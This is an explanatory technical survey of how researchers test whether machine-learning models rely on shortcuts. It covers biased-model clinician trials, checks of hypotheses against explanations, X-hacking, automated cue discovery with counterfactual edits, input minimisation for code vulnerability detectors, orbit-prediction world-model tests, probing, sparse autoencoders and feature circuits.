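The participants included 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners, and 52 people unfamiliar with the subject. Experienced developers might do better, but Adebayo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people struggled to notice a house-price model's mistakes even though they could see its coefficients, which gave a correct and simple account of the model.

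### Clinicians and biased models

A 2023 randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

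Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas the model had used.

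Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between those two losses was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit). The heatmaps may have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point benefit would not have offset the 11.3-point loss.

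The heatmaps correctly showed that the biased model was using irrelevant parts of the image, such as areas of low bone density in older patients. The University of Michigan published one case with the same article in which the highlighted areas were plainly outside the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

One reason may be that the clinicians had to recognise that the highlighted area was bone, that bone density indicates a patient's age, and that the model was relying on age too heavily. Old age does make pneumonia more likely, so it is less obviously irrelevant to the diagnosis than snow is to identifying a wolf. The clinicians were also there to diagnose patients, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues asked their students directly how the classifier worked. A hospital that wants to find shortcuts should probably assign someone to look for them before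 it uses a model, rather than expect busy clinicians to notice them.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another study in which heatmaps added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and then with SmoothGrad heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heatmaps, but the second increase was not significant. All of them followed the same order, so practice could account for part of either gain.

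Only eight of the studies in the review, or 15.7%, had a low risk of bias. Some of these measured whether people understood, trusted or liked the explanations. In a survey of 97 clinicians, for example, heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM received high trust ratings. We can't tell from such ratings whether heatmaps help people detect shortcuts, because a good explanation of a bad model should make people trust the model less.

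### Confirmation bias

People can also misread a heatmap that looks right because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and neglect evidence against it. For example, Cinà and colleagues describe a clinician who takes a highlighted liver as evidence that the model recognises fatty liver.

A short calculation shows how weak that evidence is. Suppose the clinician starts out thinking it equally likely that the model recognises fatty liver and that it responds to something else in the same region, such as a flaw in the scan. The heatmap would highlight the liver 95% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second. Seeing the liver highlighted then raises the probability that the model recognises fatty liver from 50% to

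0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The heatmap does count against a shortcut elsewhere in the image, such as a tag in the corner.

Cinà and colleagues argue that the risk of confirmation bias is greatest when a concept spans many inputs. In a table of patient data, a high score for "age" refers to something with a fixed meaning, but in an image no single pixel means "fatty liver", so the reader has to supply the concept. They cite a field experiment on risk assessment by Wan and colleagues and two studies in the real estate industry by Bauer and colleagues. Both teams found confirmation bias among people using explanations, but Cinà and colleagues say such research is still scarce.

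### Testing for semantic match

To prevent this, Cinà and colleagues propose stating the expected explanation precisely enough for a computer to check. Each hypothesis has the form "if A, then B", where A picks out the cases it covers and B describes what the explanations for those cases should look like.

Take a model that classifies photographs of roads as safe or dangerous. Condition A could be that a photograph contains both a pedestrian and a zebra crossing. Condition B could be that at least 80% of the total attribution falls inside a box drawn around the crossing. The validity of the hypothesis, a measure that comes from *ExSum*, is

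validity = P( the explanation meets B, given that the case meets A )

If 100 photographs meet A and 40 of their explanations meet B, the validity is 0.4.

Validity doesn't distinguish near misses from complete failures. Suppose one model gives the crossing 84%, 82%, 78%, 77% and 76% of the attribution in five photographs, while another gives it 84%, 82%, 10%, 8% and 5%. Both have a validity of 0.4, but only the first model's explanations consistently focus on the crossing.

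The next measure is meant to capture this consistency, which Cinà and colleagues call coherence. The investigator picks a reference case that satisfies the hypothesis and calculates how far the other explanations are from its explanation:

median distance = median of d(eᵢ, e_ref) over all cases i

Here eᵢ is the explanation of case i, e_ref is the reference explanation and d is a distance, such as the difference in the crossing's share. With the 84% photograph as the reference, the median distance is 6 percentage points for the first model and 74 for the second. Repeating the calculation with other reference cases shows how much the median distance depends on the reference.

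The median distance can still be small when a large minority of the distances are large. If the second model's shares were 84%, 82%, 81%, 8% and 5%, the median distance would be only 3 points, although the model gave the crossing little weight in two of the five photographs. It is therefore best to report validity as well.

The last measure, discrimination, is how well explanations separate the cases that satisfy the hypothesis from those that don't. It is measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen case that satisfies the hypothesis is closer to the reference than a randomly chosen case that doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Both models score 1 on the five original photographs, even though their median distances are very different.

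#### A table with a known answer

Cinà and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Each case had two continuous inputs, x₁ and x₂, and an input x₃ that was either 0 or 1. The label was "yes" when

x₁x₃ − (1 − x₃)x₁ + x₂ > 0

When x₃ is 1, the left side is x₁ + x₂. When x₃ is 0, it is −x₁ + x₂, so a negative x₁ makes "yes" more likely. For example, with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0.4, the left side is −0.6 if x₃ is 1 and 1.4 if x₃ is 0.

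They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and it predicted the labels almost perfectly. To check whether it had learned the interaction, they tested the hypothesis that the SHAP score for x₁ is positive when x₁ is negative and x₃ is 0. With distances based on all three SHAP scores, the AUC was 0.99 and the median distance was 0.20, which they considered too large for a coherent match.

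The cause was x₂, which affects the output but is irrelevant to the hypothesis. Suppose two cases have SHAP scores of (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.2, 0.1). Their scores for x₁ and x₃ are the same, but the distance between them is 0.4. When the researchers left x₂ out of the distance, the median fell to 0.09 and the AUC fell to 0.92. They concluded that the explanations matched the hypothesis.

The conclusion is probably right, but the smaller distance is weak support for it. Leaving an input out of this kind of distance can never make the distance larger, so some of the fall was guaranteed. There is also no agreed value below which a median distance counts as a match. An investigator who keeps adjusting the distance measure until the result looks good could reintroduce confirmation bias. It would be safer to choose the measure in advance.

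#### Images

One image test used MALeViC, a collection of artificial pictures of coloured shapes. The model had to decide whether the red shape was big or small compared with the others. In this dataset, a shape counts as big if its area exceeds

largest area − k · (largest area − smallest area)

where k varies around 0.29. If the largest shape covers 1,000 pixels and the smallest covers 200, the threshold is about 768 pixels. Only the red, largest and smallest shapes therefore matter.

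The model was right on 91.5% of the pictures. Its explanations matched the hypothesis that the red shape receives less than 5% of the attribution, with median distances typically about 6 percentage points. Even the three relevant shapes together tended to receive less than half of it. The measures therefore showed a good match with a hypothesis that describes bad behaviour, but not the expected match between the explanations and the shapes that define the task.

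Cinà and colleagues go too far when they say that this proves the model relied on spurious correlations. They added up the absolute scores of all the pixels, so a large background can receive a large share even if each of its pixels matters very little. A shape that covers 2% of the picture and has five times the average score per pixel would still receive only 10%. The model also has to use the other shapes to identify the largest and smallest ones. The low shares are a good reason to test the model further, for example by checking whether its answers change when an irrelevant shape moves.

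The procedure gave a more encouraging result for a model that detected vehicles in ordinary photographs with 87.6% accuracy. The explanations did not match the hypothesis that the target object receives less than 10% of the attribution. The median distance was about 45 percentage points for the hypothesis of at least 90%, much higher than for MALeViC, and Cinà and colleagues found the same for the hypothesis of less than 10%. These figures suggest that the object typically received around half of the attribution. The researchers conclude that the context played no role, but if half of the attribution fell outside the object, the background may well have mattered.

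#### Text

For text, the researchers built a shortcut into a model that answers questions about a passage. They fine-tuned one BERT model on examples in which the answer was always in the first sentence, and another on examples with answers spread throughout the passage. They then tested whether the first sentence received at least a given share of the attribution, varying that threshold from 0 to 100%.

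For the biased model, the share clustered around 50%, wherever the answer was. For the other model, it was usually between 10% and 20%, and high mainly when the first sentence contained the answer. The procedure therefore distinguished the two models, and the researchers knew in advance which one was biased.

They also knew what bias to look for. The biased model did badly on ordinary passages, so anyone who suspected a bias toward the first sentence could have found it by separately scoring questions whose answers were in later sentences.

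The procedure depends on faithful explanations, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge, and they tested it only with SHAP. In the image experiments, it checks where the attribution falls rather than what the model detects there. A clinician could confirm that 80% of the attribution falls on the liver in every patient with fatty liver and still not know whether the model responds to fat. To find out, the clinician would need cases in which the liver looks unusual for another reason, and a hypothesis about how the explanations should differ.

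### Choosing a model for its explanation

*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, shows how someone could also use explanations to mislead people deliberately. In p-hacking, a researcher tries many statistical analyses and reports only one that gives a significant result. In X-hacking, an analyst trains many models with similar accuracy and reports only one whose explanation supports the desired conclusion. For instance, a company might want to show that a protected characteristic had little influence on its decisions.

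The earlier example of a tag and a printed code that always appear together, each recorded as 1 or −1, shows why this can work. For any number w, the model

output = w · tag + (1 − w) · code

gives the same output on every real scan. On a scan with both marks, usual SHAP gives the tag a score of w and the code a score of 1 − w. An analyst who wants the tag to look irrelevant can choose w = 0. An analyst who wants the code to look as though it counts against the diagnosis can choose w = 2, which gives it a score of −1. Each explanation is faithful to its own model, but a reader who takes it as a general fact about the marks and the disease will be misled.

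Sharma and colleagues tested X-hacking on 23 public datasets. For each one, they trained a random forest with standard settings and ranked its inputs by the average size of their SHAP scores. They then looked for a model that was at least as accurate but whose top three inputs did not include the random forest's top input.

The researchers first spent an hour on each dataset running ordinary software that automatically trains and compares many models. The software optimised only for accuracy, and they examined the explanations afterwards. For about a third of the datasets, none of the more accurate models met the target, while for a similar share almost all of them did.

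They then built a search that tried to maximise accuracy while minimising the input's SHAP scores. It succeeded on 15 of the 23 datasets within an hour. It took less than six minutes on 14 of these, and three seconds on the fastest, a breast cancer dataset. The slowest, a credit risk dataset, took 55 minutes.

In a longer test, the researchers ran the search for 12 hours on each of the four most important inputs in every dataset. They found no suitable model for 20 of the 92 inputs. Simulations suggested that success depends on whether other inputs carry the same information, since a model can then use those instead without losing accuracy. If all the inputs are independent, according to Sharma and colleagues, no one can manipulate the SHAP scores without changing the accuracy.

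The search could also reverse an apparent effect. In data on heart disease, greater height lowered the predicted risk in some models that were more accurate than the random forest, but raised it or had no effect in others. An analyst could publish whichever model gave a convenient result.

These success rates depend on a modest benchmark, a random forest with default settings. The researchers also estimated SHAP scores from samples of only 100 cases, so some changes in ranking may be noise. They present no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice. But an analyst who tries several models could produce the same result unintentionally, because confirmation bias would make it seem right to stop at the first one whose explanation makes sense.

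Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers with access to the data train many plausible models and plot the explanations. If the published score is far from most of the others, the analyst may have chosen the model for its explanation. The plot would be less useful when most accurate models already give the desired explanation, because a deliberately chosen model would look typical. Analysts can also register their choice of models and settings before they see any results, which would leave them less room to search for a model that gives the explanation they want.

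## Testing reliance by changing the input or the task

Someone who doubts an explanation can test the model directly by changing one property of an input, without changing the correct answer, and checking whether the prediction changes. Researchers call such a change a counterfactual edit. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the source tag from a photograph of a horse.

One X-ray model scores scans with the earlier rule 2c + 3t, where c is cloudiness and t is 1 if the scan has a hospital tag and 0 if it doesn't. A second model uses 3c. Both report pneumonia when the score exceeds 2.5. On a tagged scan with cloudiness 0.9, they score 4.8 and 2.7, so both report pneumonia. Erasing the tag lowers the first score to 1.8 and leaves the second at 2.7, so only the first model changes its answer, even though the patient's lungs are the same. Both models could have come from the same training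 scans, so the correlation between tags and pneumonia in those scans can't show which model relies on the tag.

### Finding cues automatically

Most edits start from a cue that somebody already suspects the model relies on. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such cues in text classifiers. Its main task is natural language inference, where a pair of sentences is labeled entailment if the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradiction if the premise rules out the hypothesis, and neutral otherwise.

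A language model first reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. One rule checks whether the hypothesis contains a word like "not" or "never". Another language model checks that the code matches its description. For the MNLI dataset, 172 distinct, working rules remained from 625 proposals.

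The researchers then filtered the rules statistically. Their main measure was the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a label with and without the cue. The reported figures imply that, among 1,000 contradictions and 2,000 other pairs, the hypothesis would contain a negation in about 316 contradictions and 280 other pairs. The odds of contradiction are 316/280 ≈ 1.13 with a negation and 684/1,720 ≈ 0.40 without one, so the odds ratio is about 2.8. The researchers kept only rules whose link to a label was significant in two separate parts of the data, then selected the ten with the best overall scores.

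Up to this point the pipeline has examined only the dataset. To test a model's reliance on a cue, GPT-4o rewrites sentences to remove the cue without changing the correct answer. The rule's own code confirms that the cue has gone, and a different language model judges whether the answer is still the same. For the label y that usually accompanies the cue, the researchers measure

shift = p(y | edited pair) − p(y | original pair)

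They count the cue as verified if the probability falls by more than a small threshold, on average, and the fall is statistically significant. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more extensive pretraining. Six of the ten cues were:

| Cue | Usual label | Odds ratio | Average shift (points) | Verified on BERT | Verified on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
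| Over half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| A word like "there" or "is" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

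Nine of the ten cues passed on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee reliance. The general point is right, but the row is a poor example because its average shift is almost as large as the one for negation, which passed. The cue occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few edits to reach significance.

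The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence. Both models learned from the same data, so the correlations were identical, but RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed in response to three cues that BERT relied on.

### Whether an edit changes only the cue

The largest shift in the table, for pairs that share more than two words, is also the hardest to interpret. By the reported figures, about three quarters of all pairs have this cue, and words like "the" count, so removing it means rephrasing most of a sentence. BERT's confidence in entailment may then drop because the paraphrase is harder to process, even if BERT never used the number of shared words. The editor also removed several cues at once when they occurred together, so each shift is an upper limit on what one cue contributes, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge.

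Some edits may also change the correct answer. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 left it unchanged. If the other six turned a contradiction into something else, a perfect model's probability of contradiction would fall from 100% to 0% on those six, an average shift of −6 points across all 100. Several of the shifts for contradiction cues were not much larger. It is somewhat reassuring that RoBERTa's predictions barely moved for three of these cues, because faulty edits should have moved them too.

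The pipeline gave a very different result on film reviews, where the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The statistics picked out words such as "stupid" and "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen cues from two datasets were common enough to test on BERT, but none passed, and the average shift was less than one point.

A likely reason for this result is that each edit had to keep the review as negative or positive as before, so the editor would have replaced "stupid" with some other criticism. BERT recognised the replacement, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of words. Ravuru and Srivastava expected the result because sentiment words are part of what the task measures, but that alone doesn't explain it, since a sentiment classifier surely uses sentiment words. This test used a single training run.

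Comments from CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic language, show the opposite pattern. Removing insults such as "idiot" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest shift of any cue. Perhaps BERT recognises only some insults. But the edits may also have made the comments less toxic, in which case the model was right to change its answer. An edit can show that a prediction depends on a cue, but researchers still have to decide whether the cue is spurious, using one of the definitions in the literature.

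### Retraining, and a test for word overlap

If BERT relies on shared words, it should do badly when they are misleading. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS to check this. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, but the premise implies the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap is right on 50% of HANS.

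BERT scored about 52% on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained it alongside a small model whose only input was the verified cues. Training combined the two models' predictions, so learning what the cues already predicted would have improved the combined result little. The most successful version also gave extra weight to rare examples, such as pairs with a negation that are not contradictions. It raised BERT's HANS score by 12.58 points, to 65%, and lowered the score on ordinary MNLI examples by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained about 4 points.

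These gains support the finding that BERT relied on overlap, because they appear on examples that the editing procedure did not change. But BERT still got about a third of HANS examples wrong, and its score had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across training runs.

On CivilComments, the researchers used the cues to form balanced groups of examples and retrained only BERT's final layer. They measured accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, each combining a label with one of eight identities mentioned in the comment. This accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reported with hand-labelled groups. Six of the ten cues contained identity terms, although the pipeline had no information about identities.

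The result depended on the retraining method. The method that trains a second model on the cues gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.0%, lower than the 69.3% from a list of ten words associated with toxicity. Compared with the model trained on that list, BERT was less likely to flag innocent comments for all eight identities, but more likely to miss toxic ones. Removing this shortcut may therefore expose the same groups to more abuse.

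Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline's first two stages on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. In its safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 for being the preferred answer. In another part, length and formatting were the main cues to rejected answers, and length predicted preference even in a part designed to be neutral. In one part, none of 95 candidate cues passed the statistical tests. They did not test any reward model, so these are correlations in the data. The correlation for refusals may not be spurious, since a refusal can be the right answer to a harmful request.

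### Shrinking a program

It is hard to be sure that a rewritten sentence means the same thing. Code suits this kind of test better because people can state exactly what makes a program vulnerable. For example, if a buffer's slots are numbered 0 to 9, writing to slot 10 is an overflow whatever the variables are called, and analysis software can often detect it.

In 2020 Suneja and colleagues used this to measure what they call signal awareness. Their method, input minimisation, adapts a technique that programmers first used to shorten bug reports for the Mozilla browser:

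1. Take a program that the model correctly labels as vulnerable and split it into pieces.
2. Try each piece alone, then the program without each piece.
3. Keep a shorter version if it compiles, contains no new bug, and still gets the verdict "vulnerable".
4. If no shorter version qualifies, split the program more finely, down to single tokens.

The process stops when removing any one token would change the model's prediction or break the program. The researchers then check whether the original bug is still there. In one program, a loop copied too many characters into a buffer with room for ten. The shortened version no longer contained the line that copied them, but the model still classified it as vulnerable.

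Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that a model finds. Signal-aware recall counts a program only if the bug survives the shortening:

signal-aware recall = detections that keep the bug / all vulnerable programs

If a model finds 95 of 100 vulnerable programs and the bug survives in 58 of those 95, its recall is 95% and its signal-aware recall is 58%. The table gives the range across three kinds of neural network. The last column is signal-aware recall divided by recall.

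| Dataset | Recall | Signal-aware recall | Detections that keep the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (generated programs) | 95.4–99.7% | 58.4–62.7% | 61–63% |
| Juliet (synthetic test cases) | 98.6–99.9% | 76.0–77.0% | 77% |
| GitHub (real projects) | 54.9–69.8% | 46.2–60.8% | 84–87% |

The networks had their highest recall on the synthetic data, where their detections were least likely to depend on the bug. They missed many more flaws in real code from GitHub, but the bug remained in a larger share of those detections after the method tried to shorten the program. Some of that difference comes from the roughly one in eight GitHub detections that couldn't be shortened, mainly because the shorter versions didn't compile, and so kept their bugs automatically. Leaving these out lowers the GitHub share only to about 82–85%.

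If the shortened program no longer contains the bug, the model can reach its verdict without the bug, but it doesn't necessarily ignore bugs. Suppose a model reports a flaw whenever it detects either an overflow or a call to the function printf. If a program has both, the shortened version may keep either one, depending on which pieces the search removes first. Suneja and colleagues describe their figure as an upper bound on signal awareness, since an even shorter version without the bug may exist. The printf example shows that the figure can also be too low. Shortened programs are sometimes strange, with empty loops and stray variable names, so the model's verdict on them may not reflect how it handles ordinary code.

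Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, added the shortened programs to the training data, labelling each by whether it still had its bug. This raised signal awareness by a factor of up to 4.8. Starting training with the simplest programs raised it by up to 32%. A 4.8-fold increase requires a starting level of about 21% or lower, so at least one of their models began far below those in the table.

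### Pretrained models of code

Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, studied four pretrained transformers that detect vulnerabilities. They compared the tokens that mattered most to each model, according to attribution scores and attention, with two kinds of relevant code. The first was any statement where a flaw could arise, such as a memory allocation or an array access. The second was the buggy path, the sequence of statements that leads to the error.

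The alignment score is the number of tokens that are both relevant and among the model's top-ranked tokens, divided by the number that are in either set. If 20 tokens are relevant and 5 of them are among the model's top 20, the score is 5/35, or about 14%. When tokens were ranked by attribution, the median scores were between 10% and 20% for potentially vulnerable statements and at most 5% for buggy paths.

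These scores are low, and chance could explain some of them. If the relevant statements make up a quarter of a program, tokens chosen at random will also score about 14%. The comparison also depends on attribution and attention, which may not show what the model uses.

The same researchers ran a more direct test by changing the input. They copied the potentially vulnerable statements to the front of each program and fine-tuned the models on the modified programs. F1 scores improved in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 9.57 points. The copied code added no new information, so the models had probably not been making full use of those statements. When the researchers instead marked the statements in place, scores improved in only seven combinations, and one score fell from 58.8 to 4.7.

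Evidence about newer language models is less direct. Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite evaluations in which leading models did little better than guessing when vulnerable and safe code were very similar. They propose that these models do detect signs of a flaw, but that information about what the code does overwhelms those signs. They found that in deep layers, the difference between the average activations for vulnerable and safe programs was less than 5% of the total activation magnitude.

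A classifier can easily use a small difference in activations. If vulnerable programs all produce the activations (100, 1) and safe ones (100, −1), the difference is only about 2% of the activations' size, but the second number separates the two groups perfectly. The difference could also reflect anything else that distinguishes the groups in the dataset, such as program length. Shan and colleagues report that a classifier trained on the intermediate layers of a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed much larger models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Neither the accuracy figures nor the activations show whether the classifier would still label a program "vulnerable" after the bug was removed.

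### Giving the model a new task

A tester can also keep the inputs the same and change the task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to test whether a model that predicts orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. Kepler predicted planets' positions accurately by fitting ellipses, decades before Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Both accounts fit the same positions, so accurate predictions can't show which one a model has learned.

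The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

They then tested how the model generalised from a few examples of a new task. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of the bodies (their masses, relative positions and relative velocities) determines what happens next. They made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of this state, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. If the model had organised its knowledge around the state, the copies should have treated orbits in similar states alike. They often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

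In another test, the new task was to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. A comparison model that received the true state produced Newton's law every time.

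Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this, because a search for a formula that fits noisy predictions will return some odd formula, and may return a different one when the sample changes. It is safer to conclude only that the predicted forces did not follow Newton's law.

There is also a physical objection to the test. The force on a light planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but nobody could work out that mass from the planet's path, because the path hardly depends on it. The researchers partly addressed this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the motion depends on both masses. That model did no better, and its formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

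In a similar test, researchers trained models on sequences of moves from the board game Othello and then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions contained errors, but the wrong boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right ones. This suggests that the models had kept what they needed to predict a legal move and lost other details of the position. On a measure of whether a model treats identical boards alike, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70, about the same as an untrained one at 0.71.

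#### A reply to the orbit study

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the model's design. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of position from its token representations had an R² of 0.86, which makes it difficult to compute a distance, let alone a force.

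The researchers trained new transformers on a simpler problem, one planet around a fixed sun, with ordinary numbers as coordinates. Small random errors in the training inputs taught the models to recover from their own mistakes. They then varied how many past positions a model could use. In models that used 100 positions, which they call Keplerian, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). In models that used only two, which they call Newtonian, the probe could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

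Two positions are enough because, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · Δt²

A model that receives only two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force for a planet of fixed mass. The equation also weakens the evidence from the probe. Adding and subtracting the three positions gives the acceleration, so a linear probe could find it in a model that only stores its inputs and its prediction.

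The reply shows that the way a model receives its data affects what it learns, and that the original result doesn't hold for every transformer. But Liu and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models on new tasks, so we don't know whether the Newtonian model would pass the test that the original model failed. The Keplerian models predicted orbits more accurately over many steps, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have rejected the model with the clearest representation of force.

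### Whether such tests make explanations unnecessary

When a developer suspects a cue and can edit it cleanly, an explanation adds little. In other cases, the tests need something the developer may not have. UNMASK can find only cues that fit into a line of code, which excludes most cues involving topic or style. Input minimisation works without a suspected cue, but it needs software that can recognise the bug in whatever remains, and no comparable tool can determine whether a fragment of an X-ray still shows pneumonia. The test devised by Vafa and colleagues requires someone to propose a world model (an account of the states behind the data), which they list as a limitation.

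Explanations can suggest cues to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the blue padding around aeroplanes by grouping heatmaps, then confirmed that the network relied on it by changing the padding. A test can also correct an explanation. SemanticLens identified palm trees as a cue for "Ox", but palm trees alone rarely fooled the classifier.

Candidate cues can also come from the training data alone. The language model in UNMASK received only the training examples and no information about the classifier, yet it rediscovered the known problems with word overlap and negation. This approach works for cues that a reader of the data would notice. It is less likely to find the kind of texture that Ilyas and colleagues studied, which predicts the label but is invisible to people. To design an edit for such a cue, a developer would first need some account of what the model detects.

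## Interventions inside the model

Editing an input can show that an answer depends on a cue, but not what the model does between the input and the answer. In the strongest sense, a model matches its task only if each step of the task corresponds to something inside the model that varies in the same way and has the same effect on the answer.

In school addition, someone who adds 27 and 64 adds 7 and 4, writes down 1, carries 1, and then adds 2, 6 and the carried 1. A model counts as using this method if some part of it tracks whether there is a carry, and if changing that part changes the tens digit accordingly. Correct sums alone don't show this, because there are other ways to add. To check, researchers have to change the model's internal activations and see how the output changes, which they call an intervention.

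### Probing

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers between 2016 and 2019 used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, to build an extensive catalogue of what those activations contain. Typical studies tested whether a probe could recover sentence length or a word's grammatical category.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model with one added neuron, which is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it never changes the model's output, but a probe could still read the subject's gender from it perfectly.

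Ordinary networks can hold information they don't use. Hermann and Lampinen, for example, recovered colour, shape and texture from untrained image networks. A probe may also compute something the model never does. If a layer stores two yes/no inputs separately, a probe with hidden units can learn to compute their XOR.

An intervention can settle whether the model uses what a probe has found. Suppose that the X-ray models 2c + 3t and 3c both have a hidden unit for the tag, with an output weight of 0 in the second. A probe detects the tag equally well in both. Setting the tag's unit from 1 to 0 lowers the score of the first model by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. Researchers call this change the indirect effect of the activation:

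indirect effect = m(x, with activation a set to a′) − m(x)

Here m is some number that summarises the output, such as the pneumonia score.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes only help people who already have a property in mind. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for candidate features without such a list. Because of superposition, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE therefore rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

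x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a direction, fᵢ is the amount of it (never negative), b is a constant and ε is the part the SAE fails to reproduce. Training adjusts the dictionary to make

‖ε‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

small on average. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using little of the dictionary.

The earlier layer with two units and three features, spaced 120 degrees apart, shows what the second term does. The three directions add up to zero, so the point (1, 0) could mean either a tag of strength 1, or a tag of strength 2 with a pacemaker and a broken rib, each of strength 1. Both combinations reproduce the point exactly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so the SAE represents the point as the tag alone. This is correct if such features rarely occur together, which is an assumption about the data.

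The SAE's features come without labels, so people or another language model describe each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. These descriptions may be wrong. Lee and colleagues point out further problems with intervening on features. Changing one feature can affect several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

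### Circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features instead of neurons. A circuit is the set of parts that carries out a behaviour. They used Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters, and trained SAEs with 64 features for every activation in a layer. The SAEs did not reproduce 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, so the researchers included these errors as parts of the circuit.

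Measuring the indirect effect of every feature separately would take too many runs. A faster estimate multiplies the gradient of m with respect to each feature by the size of the change in that feature. This can be badly wrong when the gradient changes along the way. In the X-ray network 3t + 2 · ReLU(c − t), erasing the tag from a scan with cloudiness 0.9 lowers the score from 3 to 1.8, a fall of 1.2. The gradient before the tag is erased is 3, because the ReLU is off, so the estimated fall is 3. Marks and colleagues mainly used a better estimate based on integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten points along the path from the original value to the changed one. In this example, the gradient is 3 for the first tenth of the path and 1 for the rest, so its average over the whole path is exactly 1.2.

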